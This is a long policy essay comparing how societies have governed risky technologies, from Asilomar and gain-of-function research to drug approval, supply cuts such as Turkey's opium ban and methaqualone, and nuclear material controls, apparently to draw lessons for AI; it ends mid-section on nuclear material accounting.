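People living near the laboratories had no vote at Asilomar and did not depend on research grants. In the summer of 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in the city. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board met twice a week through the autumn, heard scientists explain and dispute the experiments, and recommended stricter rules than the NIH's. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that permitted the research and provided for a biohazards committee and regular inspections.

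Cambridge became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, although many scientists had expected such rules to drive research away. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had similar regulations. Scheffler argues that the rules helped because companies that had to raise money and build factories valued knowing what their neighbors would accept, while a town without an ordinance could turn against them at any time. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway, so the growth alone does not prove that the rules helped, but it does show that the industry could thrive under strict local rules.

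Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* concludes more broadly that self-policing by scientists was a small part of a much longer public negotiation. That is a fair correction to the usual story for the cities that held hearings, but in the rest of the country the NIH system that grew out of Asilomar provided most of the oversight.

### What the conference left out

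Critics have long complained that the Asilomar scientists set the terms of their own regulation. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the NIH had a conflict of interest because it both paid for the research and policed it. The group Science for the People wrote to the conference that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own. The participants received the letter but never formally discussed it. GMWatch (2025), a campaign site critical of genetic modification, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who observed that the meeting dealt with the safety of the tools and excluded the purposes people might use them for.

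Money was another omission. Cobb (2025), a historian of genetics, reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Berg learned a few weeks beforehand that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

The organisers also kept weapons off the agenda. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes Baltimore's opening remarks, in which he called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then ruled the subject out. One working group wanted the conference to call for an international ban on engineering microbes for military purposes. The organisers left this call out of their statement because some participants regarded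 any permanent prohibition as an infringement of free inquiry.

Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 revived these arguments. Luis Campos, the historian who led the commemorative meeting, told participants that people remember the conference as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, or an elite's attempt to escape oversight (reported in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a time but eventually led to distrust.

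The anniversary meeting tried to repair the omissions by inviting 300 people from six continents, including social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous communities, and by discussing weapons, ownership and the environment. It ended without a common statement. The participants later published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of them (Rice University, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*). The narrow guest list and agenda of 1975 probably made agreement possible, but they also meant that nobody at Asilomar asked the Soviet delegates about military research. Cobb says members of that delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme.

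### The Biological Weapons Convention

The organisers could set weapons aside partly because a treaty already dealt with them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. It bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine but not to use as a weapon. The treaty's members confirmed in 1980 that it covers recombinant DNA. The NIH committee relied on the treaty in June 1982, when it declined to add its own prohibition on weapons work to the Guidelines.

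The Biological Weapons Convention bans work according to its purpose, which is hard to enforce because vaccine research and weapons research can use the same equipment and organisms. The convention has no inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created one, arguing that it would fail to detect violations and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

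The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records, violated it from the start. It had launched a programme, code-named FERMENT, to use recombinant DNA in weapons before Asilomar. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued over the cause until President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. A large, illegal programme survived for nearly two decades, including thirteen years after an accident that other governments knew about and found suspicious.

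Imperiale and Casadevall take a more favorable view of the treaty. It has 188 member states, and they know of no documented case in its fifty years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. The treaty may deserve only part of the credit. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who helped persuade President Nixon to give them up, had written privately in 1968 that it would be "lunacy" to use such weapons. Joining the treaty required little sacrifice from states that saw little military value in them. The treaty made abstaining from biological weapons a shared norm, but it did not stop the government known to have wanted them most.

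### Research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new ability or improve an existing one. Much of it is harmless, such as adapting a virus to grow well in the laboratory for vaccine production. The policy dispute concerns work that could make a pathogen more contagious or deadly in people. The dispute became public in 2011, when two teams reported that they had made a bird-flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year from January 2012.

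In 2014 several accidents at US government laboratories, including the mishandling of anthrax, weakened confidence that even the best facilities were safe. That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who were already funded to pause their work too. The NIH soon exempted several projects. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review for proposals that might create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. The review panel considered only three projects in its first few years. Critics thought this was far too few, since the agency that wanted to fund the work also decided what to send for review.

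Experts still disagree about the risks and benefits of the research. In 2014 two American epidemiologists, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, replied that with his laboratory's precautions this would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The two sides disagreed about how often infected workers would go unnoticed and whether a strain adapted to ferrets would spread among people. Supporters hoped the research would help them recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses early and prepare vaccines, while opponents thought safer experiments could provide most of the same knowledge.

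President Trump imposed a wider restriction in May 2025. Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a new policy, and ended funding for such work in countries such as China and Iran. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The NIH told its grant holders to check their own projects by the end of June, and in July it suspended work under dozens of grants, including some for tuberculosis studies, which the 2014 pause had not affected. The White House missed the 120-day deadline for the replacement policy in early September 2025, which left the prohibition in force without a settled definition of the research it covered.

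Like the 1976 Guidelines, the order relies on the threat of losing federal money for enforcement. That works for universities, but a company or foundation that pays for its own experiments has no grant to lose. To address this gap, the order asks officials for a strategy on research without federal funding, including possible legislation.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create "mirror" bacteria, and on funders not to support the attempt, unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each to build their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists warned that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to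 recognise such a bacterium, and that predators that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to consume it.

The scientists proposed restricting work on self-reproducing mirror cells but not on useful mirror molecules. The molecules cannot reproduce, and some may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Restricting only the cells would give up few foreseeable benefits. The scientists also thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, which left time to act before companies or laboratories had invested heavily in one.

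The proposal gained support quickly. Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, an advocacy newsletter that usually criticises biologists for laxity, reports general agreement at the 2025 Asilomar meeting on drawing red lines around mirror life and weapons research. Biologists give up little by agreeing not to build mirror life while nobody can build it. The agreement will be harder to maintain if the necessary techniques become cheap, because the proposal has no legal force and a single laboratory could ignore it.

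### Screening DNA orders

Governments can direct biological research through the companies that synthesize DNA. Instead of cutting a gene out of an organism, a researcher can now send its sequence to one of these companies, which makes the DNA chemically and mails it. Most customers want the DNA for ordinary research or drug development, but someone without access to a dangerous pathogen might try to order parts of its genome, and the supplier is well placed to notice.

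When a DNA supplier screens an order, software first compares the sequence with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist judges whether the match matters, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also checks who the customer is, whether their institution exists, and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. A vaccine laboratory with the right permits can therefore receive DNA that the company would refuse to sell to an unknown buyer. The company keeps records and can report suspicious orders to the authorities.

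Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen in this way. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Other suppliers may screen less thoroughly or not at all, which saves them money. Benchtop synthesisers let customers make DNA in their own laboratories without an outside supplier, so synthesis may go unscreened unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine.

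Screening can also miss orders it should catch. With the approval of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers with disguised orders for fragments of a regulated virus, and reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped them. None of the fragments was dangerous by itself. The result shows that many companies' checks would not stop a knowledgeable buyer, though an ordinary criminal might still lack the considerable skill needed to assemble a virus. Artificial intelligence makes screening harder because design software can propose proteins that work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. One of the 2025 appeals calls for "AI-resilient" screening and for confidential logs of orders, which might let investigators connect purchases from different suppliers.

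American rules have again depended on federal funding. In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which recipients of federal research funds were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Private buyers could still use suppliers that didn't. The May 2025 executive order called for a revised or replacement framework within 90 days, but that deadline also passed without one. At the end of 2025 no federal law required every supplier to screen.

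Legislators have since considered making screening compulsory. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would oblige sellers of certain biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA of concern, to check their orders and customers. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill under which the Commerce Department would write screening rules for American suppliers. A legal duty would protect careful companies from competitors that undercut them by skipping the checks. The duty would still stop at the border unless other countries adopted similar laws or domestic buyers and machines had to meet the same standard.

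### Why the two paths diverged

Genetic engineering and pandemic research raised much the same worst-case fear, an epidemic that started in a laboratory, but scientists could gather evidence about genetic engineering more safely. They could test whether E. coli K-12 survived in the gut or passed on its genes, and a mistake in those tests would probably have done little harm. Nobody can safely test whether an enhanced influenza virus would spread among people. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who was at Asilomar, wondered how anyone could establish the danger "without taking a minimum of risk". That minimum was small enough to accept with K-12, and each reassuring result justified a looser rule.

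Supervisors could also tell harmless recombinant DNA work from dangerous work in most cases by looking at the organism and the inserted gene, without knowing the researcher's intentions. A bacterium that makes insulin, for example, is of little use to an attacker. Beneficial and harmful uses are harder to separate in research on making viruses more contagious, because a weapons programme can learn which mutations are dangerous from the same published results that help a public-health agency recognise them. DNA suppliers can separate these uses somewhat better because they know who is buying, but they have to take the buyer's stated purpose partly on trust.

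Accidents in genetic engineering and pathogen research differ just as much in how reversible they are. Brenner had warned before Asilomar that in biology "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious". In June 1982 a technician at Biogen, a biotechnology company in Cambridge, poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company's president had to take samples from the sewers and answer to city officials, but there was no outbreak. In 1977, by contrast, a strain of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier returned and spread around the world. Its genes had barely changed, so many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Its descendants circulated for more than thirty years.

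Commercial interest may explain part of the difference too. Recombinant DNA soon had the support of companies, investors and patients, and Scheffler estimates that commercial work came to account for at least 95 percent of its use in the Boston area. Cobb notes that gain-of-function research has no commercial implications, so few people outside the field lose money when a government restricts it. The case of mirror life suggests that commercial interest is not the whole explanation. Some of the scientists who called for a halt had been working toward a mirror cell, and they gave up that research because they thought the worst case was too severe to risk.

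## What happened when dangerous drugs were supervised, and when their supply was cut?

Governments have both supervised dangerous drugs and cut their supply, and the results are easier to measure than in cryptography or biology because hospitals and coroners record overdoses and birth defects. Drugs also already have users. A patient in pain or a person addicted to heroin will look for another source when the supply is cut, whereas biologists could give up on mirror cells with little loss to anyone.

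### The approval gate

From 1938, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration only that a new medicine was safe, and could start selling it if the agency did not object in time. In October 1962, Congress required companies to also prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked for a stated use, and to wait for the agency's approval before selling it.

After laboratory and animal studies, the company asks permission to test the drug on people. Phase 1 looks for safe doses, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. If the results satisfy the FDA, it approves the drug with a label that lists its use, doses and known dangers. The manufacturer must report harmful effects after the drug goes on sale, and the agency can require stronger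 warnings or withdraw its approval. Some proposals for frontier AI borrow this sequence.

The FDA also applied the new standard to medicines it had cleared on safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 such products ineffective.

The amendments also delayed new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that about 40 new drugs a year had reached the American market in the decade before the amendments, and about 16 a year in the period just after. The law was probably only part of the reason, since introductions fell in other countries too. Some of the missing drugs would not have worked. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. He gave particular attention to beta blockers, useful heart drugs that British doctors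 could prescribe years before American doctors could. But the delay also protected Americans from one beta blocker, practolol, which turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining and which its maker withdrew from general use in the mid-1970s.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and typical review times for new drugs fell from about two years to about one. The standard of proof stayed the same, so some of the earlier delay had evidently come from a shortage of reviewers. Tomas Philipson, an economist, and his colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs that later proved unsafe had taken 56,000 years at most.

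### Thalidomide's return

Congress passed the 1962 amendments under political pressure created by thalidomide. A West German company introduced the drug as a sedative in the 1950s, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for morning sickness. Manufacturers withdrew it in 1961, after about 10,000 serious birth defects, according to Pharmaceutical Online (1998). It never went on sale in the United States because the FDA was worried about nerve damage in patients, according to CenterWatch's profile of the drug, and the agency was still waiting for answers when the birth defects came to light. The old law kept thalidomide off the market partly by luck. It also let the American distributor give samples to more than a thousand doctors in the name of research, and at least 17 affected children were born in the United States.

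In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to a leprosy patient who could not sleep, and the patient's painful skin sores healed. By the mid-1990s, Americans with AIDS were getting the drug from unofficial buyers' clubs to treat weight loss and mouth ulcers. If the FDA had refused to approve thalidomide, this supply would have continued without supervision. In July 1998 the agency approved it for the leprosy sores, on condition that every prescriber, pharmacy and patient enrolled in a closed distribution programme.

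Under the programme set out in an FDA document (2013), a woman who could become pregnant had to use two methods of contraception from four weeks before treatment until four weeks after it. She needed a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours before her first prescription, then took one every week for a month and every four weeks after that. Each month she also answered a confidential telephone survey before her doctor could write another prescription. If she became pregnant, she had to stop taking the drug. The manufacturer, Celgene, then notified the FDA within 24 hours, investigated the cause and followed any child's health for a year.

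About 124,000 patients enrolled between September 1998 and the end of 2004, and some 6,000 of them were women who could become pregnant. *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006) found that 72 of these women had a positive pregnancy test, but 69 of these were false positives. Of the other three women, one was pregnant while taking the drug and miscarried, and two had become pregnant before receiving it.

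That is a very good result for such a dangerous drug, although the patients made it easier to achieve. Only one in twenty could become pregnant, and most were seriously ill with cancer, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate. The count also depends on doctors doing the tests. Insurance claims for thalidomide and two related cancer drugs show both required tests before treatment for only 12 percent of the women who needed them. The true figure is probably higher, because the claims omit tests that weren't billed to an insurer, but some doctors may have skipped the tests.

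Brazil kept using thalidomide for leprosy under looser controls. In 1996 a South American research network reported 34 children affected by the drug who were born after 1965, most of them in parts of Brazil where leprosy was common. Brazil also had more leprosy patients of childbearing age, so the looser controls do not fully explain these cases.

The American programme controlled who received thalidomide and how they took it, but largely let doctors decide which diseases to treat with it. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, and from mid-2001 to the end of 2004 more than 88 percent of thalidomide use was for cancer. The FDA did not approve it for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, until May 2006. Limiting the drug to its approved use would have denied it to most of the people who benefited.

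Celgene also profited from the closed system. It patented the programme and, citing the safety rules, refused to sell samples to companies that wanted to make cheaper copies. In 2019 Congress gave such companies the right to sue for samples.

### Isotretinoin, where pregnancies continued

Isotretinoin clears severe acne that other drugs cannot, but taking it during pregnancy makes malformations about 25 times as likely. The FDA approved it in 1982, and for two decades its manufacturers tried warnings and voluntary registries, but women taking the drug still became pregnant. In 2004 four manufacturers licensed Celgene's patents to build a stricter system. The March of Dimes, a birth defects charity, warned that isotretinoin would be far harder to control than thalidomide because millions of women of childbearing age used it, Baseline magazine reported.

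The resulting programme, iPLEDGE, started in 2006. It combines prescriber and pharmacy certification with monthly pregnancy tests, two forms of contraception and a limit of 30 days' supply at a time. By 2023 it had more than 20,000 active prescribers and 50,000 pharmacies, and was enrolling over 300,000 new patients a year, according to the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023).

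*iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), by the manufacturers' group IPMG, reports fewer than one pregnancy a year per 1,000 female patients who could conceive. Because the programme had so many patients, there were still 184 pregnancies with actual or possible exposure to the drug in the programme's sixteenth year. The programme had also detected at least 516 pregnancies before the women started the drug.

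Studies disagree about how much iPLEDGE reduced pregnancies among women taking isotretinoin. Maro, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Exposures to Teratogenic Medications Science & Practice*, reviewed them for a conference on birth defects. In one study, women on isotretinoin had about a fifth of the pregnancy risk of women taking other acne drugs. But a comparison of the periods before and after iPLEDGE began found no significant change, with a margin of error that included both a reduction of almost two-thirds and an increase of more than half. Women on isotretinoin had received warnings since the 1980s, and much of their caution may therefore have predated the stricter programme.

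Results for mycophenolate, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, help explain why pregnancies kept occurring among isotretinoin patients. Its programme more than halved the risk that a woman would already be pregnant when she started treatment, but made no difference to how many women conceived during treatment. A pharmacist can withhold a drug until a pregnancy test comes back negative, but nobody can check whether a patient uses contraception at home. More than 96 percent of the isotretinoin patients who became pregnant in the sixteenth year had passed the monthly comprehension test at the first attempt, so lack of information was not the main problem.

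The rules also kept some patients from treatment. After iPLEDGE began, isotretinoin use fell by 46 percent among women and 23 percent among men. A woman who failed to collect her first prescription within seven days of her pregnancy test had to wait at least 19 days from that test before taking another. This happened to 15 to 20 percent of female patients who could conceive, and over about five years the wait revealed 12 pregnancies. In December 2021 the manufacturers moved the programme to a new computer system, and many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in, which interrupted treatment for weeks.

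In February 2026 the FDA approved looser rules for iPLEDGE. According to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, they end the 19-day wait and let doctors accept home pregnancy tests once treatment has started, although some patients have falsified such tests. Doctors also no longer have to record monthly counselling for patients who cannot become pregnant. The FDA (2026) later moved the start date from August to 15 November to allow more testing of the computer system.

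Few medicines have such strict controls. Maro and colleagues count 140 drugs known to harm a developing fetus, and only nine of them have an active programme of this kind. In a study of 3.4 million American pregnancies between 2006 and 2017, 1.71 percent involved exposure to a drug with a known risk, but only 0.02 percent involved a drug with a special programme. Protection against birth defects therefore depends mostly on ordinary labels and doctors' advice, and most exposures involve drugs controlled this way.

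### Turkey's opium ban

Opium poppies yield morphine, which is used in hospitals and is also the raw material for heroin. In the 1960s Turkish farmers grew poppies legally for a state buyer but sold part of the crop to smugglers, who supplied heroin laboratories around Marseille. American officials said this route provided 80 percent of the heroin in the United States, though they had little evidence for the figure. Under American pressure, Turkey announced in June 1971 that it would ban poppy growing after the following year's harvest. The United States promised about $35 million in compensation.

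Heroin became scarce and expensive on the American East Coast in 1972 and 1973. Turkey's poppy ban was only partly responsible, because French police had also closed several heroin laboratories in Marseille. The shortage did not last, and by the mid-1970s Mexico supplied most American heroin. Turkish farmers, who had also used the poppies for cooking oil and animal feed, resented the ban, and a new government lifted it in July 1974.

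Turkey then changed how farmers harvested the crop. They had traditionally cut the green seed capsules and scraped off the opium that oozed out. A farmer can easily hide a lump of this opium, and a smuggler can turn it into heroin with simple equipment. Under the new rules, licensed farmers had to leave the capsules uncut and sell them dried to the state grain board. The dried material, called poppy straw, is less than 1 percent morphine by weight, and extracting the morphine takes a factory. Cut capsules have visible scars, so an inspector can spot a violation by walking through the field.

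The US State Department and the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties for the United Nations, have since found no significant diversion from Turkey's licensed crop. Small amounts could have escaped notice, but large-scale cutting would have been hard to hide. India, which still licenses farmers to collect opium gum, has had persistent trouble with diversion. Turkey's farmers also had a dependable legal market. Since 1981, American rules have required drug manufacturers to buy at least 80 percent of their opiate raw material from Turkey and India.

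Licensing solved Turkey's diversion problem but did not end the heroin trade. Smugglers kept carrying Afghan heroin through Turkey to Europe, and the Mexican suppliers who had replaced the Turkish ones stayed in business. But the ban had not ended the trade either, and licensing preserved the farmers' income and the supply of morphine for hospitals.

### Cutting off methamphetamine's ingredients

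Precursors are chemicals that become part of a finished drug. Illicit laboratories commonly make methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold and allergy medicines. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that together supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's illicit methamphetamine.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the closures as a natural experiment, mainly comparing Californian records from before and after. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by half, admissions for treatment by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. Admissions for heroin and cocaine stayed about the same, so a general change in drug use is an unlikely explanation.

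The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests took up to eighteen months to approach their old levels. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime, even while the drug was scarce. The operation probably helped the people it kept out of hospital, but producers found other suppliers within a few months.

Later laws limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy. States introduced these limits at different times, and *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that had them with states that did not yet. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36 percent, but use of the drug did not measurably change. Most users switched to Mexican methamphetamine. One study that compared areas at different distances from the border estimated that these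 imports offset between 62 and 83 percent of the price rise the limits would otherwise have caused. Closing home laboratories was still useful because they catch fire and leave toxic waste.

Some controls had longer effects. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of them effective. After a 2006 American rule on sodium permanganate, a chemical used to process cocaine, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 32 percent. Consumption had hardly recovered eight years later. The interventions that failed usually targeted a chemical that large producers did not use, targeted small producers who mattered little to the market, or were easy for suppliers to get around. Other events at the time might have influenced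 the results in about a quarter of the studies, and cocaine use could have fallen for reasons other than the rule.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. People who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the original with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Pain patients who swallowed their pills whole could continue as before, so the change seemed to block misuse while barely affecting medical use.

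Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent over the next four years, while the American death rate from heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. These national figures cannot show whether one change caused the other, because states were also closing corrupt pain clinics and monitoring prescriptions.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore compared states, reasoning that the new pill would matter most where people had misused the old one most. Before 2010, heroin deaths were almost unrelated to a state's rate of OxyContin misuse. From 2011, they rose faster in states where misuse had been more common. Each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.2 to 3.6 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, depending on which other factors the calculation included. Misuse of painkillers in general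 did not predict the increase, which points to OxyContin in particular. The result held when the researchers left out Florida, where the authorities had cracked down hardest on pain clinics.

They concluded that the new pill might explain as much as 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Total overdose deaths did not change, because the extra heroin deaths roughly offset any reduction in deaths from other opioids. The 80 percent figure assumes that the pattern across states also holds for the country as a whole. Heroin use was already rising before 2010, as other researchers have objected, but that does not explain why deaths suddenly began to climb faster, or why they sped up most in the states that had relied on OxyContin.

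The change could still have prevented some people from starting to misuse opioids, as Alpert told the American Economic Association. But Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period the new pill had caused illicit drug markets to grow. Purdue had separated the harmful use from the beneficial one fairly well. However, people already addicted could buy heroin, whose strength and contents they could not know, and making the pill harder to misuse did nothing to treat their addiction.

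### Methaqualone, a restriction that lasted

Methaqualone, a sedative sold in the United States as Quaalude, is the usual example of a supply cut that worked. Doctors began prescribing it there in the 1960s, and it soon became a popular party drug. Congress and the DEA tightened prescription rules, but smugglers brought in counterfeit tablets that illicit manufacturers in Colombia pressed from imported powder.

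That powder came from a few legitimate factories in countries including Hungary, West Germany and China. In the early 1980s Gene Haislip, a senior DEA official, persuaded their governments to stop or restrict exports. The last American manufacturer stopped making the drug around the end of 1983, and Congress banned its medical use the following year. In a national survey, the share of high-school seniors who had taken methaqualone in the past year fell from 7.6 percent in 1981 to 1.5 percent in 1987. Some of that drop reflects a broader decline in teenage drug use, since use of several other drugs fell in the same years, but methaqualone almost disappeared from the American market and never came back.

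Methaqualone was unusually easy to restrict. Making it from basic chemicals required skill, few factories did so, and doctors had other sedatives to prescribe, so patients lost little. In the later 1980s Haislip tried the same approach with ephedrine, which also came from a few factories. Makers of cold medicines objected, and Congress exempted their tablets, which methamphetamine producers then bought in bulk. These companies had millions of ordinary customers, while methaqualone had hardly any defenders left. Methaqualone still survived in South Africa, where illicit laboratories make it and people commonly smoke it with cannabis.

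### What Schedule I cost psychedelic research

The 1970 Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs that the government considers to have a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. It has included LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic" mushrooms, from the start, and the DEA added MDMA, or ecstasy, in the 1980s.

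In the 1950s and 1960s, psychiatrists gave LSD and similar drugs to tens of thousands of patients to treat alcoholism, anxiety in the dying and other conditions. By the late 1970s this research had almost stopped in the United States, and it revived only slowly from the 1990s. Schedule I never made the research illegal, but scientists needed the FDA's permission, a separate DEA registration, secure storage and a lawful source of the drug. Researchers reported that registration alone could take more than a year. Moving a drug to a lower schedule required evidence of medical value, and these rules made that evidence hard to collect.

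Scheduling was only one cause of the decline. Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, stopped supplying it to researchers in the mid-1960s, before the act existed. Many of the early studies also lacked proper comparison groups, so they could not meet the standard of proof that Congress had set in 1962. Nobody knows how many useful treatments patients missed in the lost decades. If psychedelics turn out to help only a few patients, the loss was small, but the restrictions delayed the trials that would have settled the question.

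The trials now under way have produced mixed results. In August 2024 the FDA declined to approve MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for another large trial. One problem was that most participants could tell whether they had received the drug or a placebo, which might have influenced how much better they said they felt. In June 2025 Compass Pathways, a British company, reported that after six weeks a single dose of psilocybin had reduced depression scores by 3.6 points more than a placebo, on a 60-point scale. The benefit was modest, but the participants had already tried other treatments without improving.

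Congress eased the research rules in July 2025, in a law that also tightened controls on variants of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid. Scientists with certain federal funding or FDA permission for a trial can now use a shorter registration process to study Schedule I drugs. At the start of 2026, psilocybin, LSD and MDMA were still in Schedule I. Oregon and Colorado license centers where adults can take psilocybin under supervision, although federal law forbids it. If the FDA approves a medicine that contains a Schedule I drug and the health department recommends a lower schedule, the DEA has 90 days to move that medicine out of Schedule I.

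## Did control of materials make nuclear and chemical technology easier to steer?

Methaqualone was easy to restrict because only a few factories could make its powder. Nuclear weapons have an even tighter bottleneck, since every bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes specialised plants that few countries have. Chemical weapons are harder to control this way because some of their ingredients are industrial chemicals that factories produce in thousands of tonnes to make plastics and ink and to treat water. Governments have tried to channel both technologies by allowing civilian use under inspection.

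### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. A 1946 law stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, a wartime partner in building the bomb. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952.

In his 1953 speech to the United Nations, *Atoms for Peace*, President Eisenhower accepted that nuclear knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency, which would allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity. The plan could begin before governments agreed on worldwide inspection, which earlier talks had failed to settle. The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to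 legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and draw public attention away from weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It never became much of a bank for nuclear material, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. It became best known for its inspections.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, turned Eisenhower's offer into a bargain. The text (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must let the IAEA inspect the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and can expect help in developing it. The nuclear-weapon states promise not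 to help others get the bomb, and every member undertakes to negotiate toward disarmament.

The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and many countries without nuclear weapons regard this as a broken promise. A member can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

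### Why uranium and plutonium are control points

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. Enrichment plants usually raise the share by spinning uranium gas through a long series of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside any reactor that runs on uranium, but a country has to extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel behind heavy shielding, a step called reprocessing.

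A country with a reactor but no enrichment or reprocessing plant therefore cannot easily make a bomb. The plants are harder to classify as civilian or military. Natural uranium contains about 140 unwanted atoms for every atom of uranium-235, and fuel enriched to 5 percent contains 19. Enriching uranium to 5 percent takes roughly 70 percent of the work needed to enrich it to 90 percent, so a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel is a considerable head start toward a bomb.

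Inspectors deal with this by measuring material. They divide a plant into areas and compare what each area should contain with what it does contain:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

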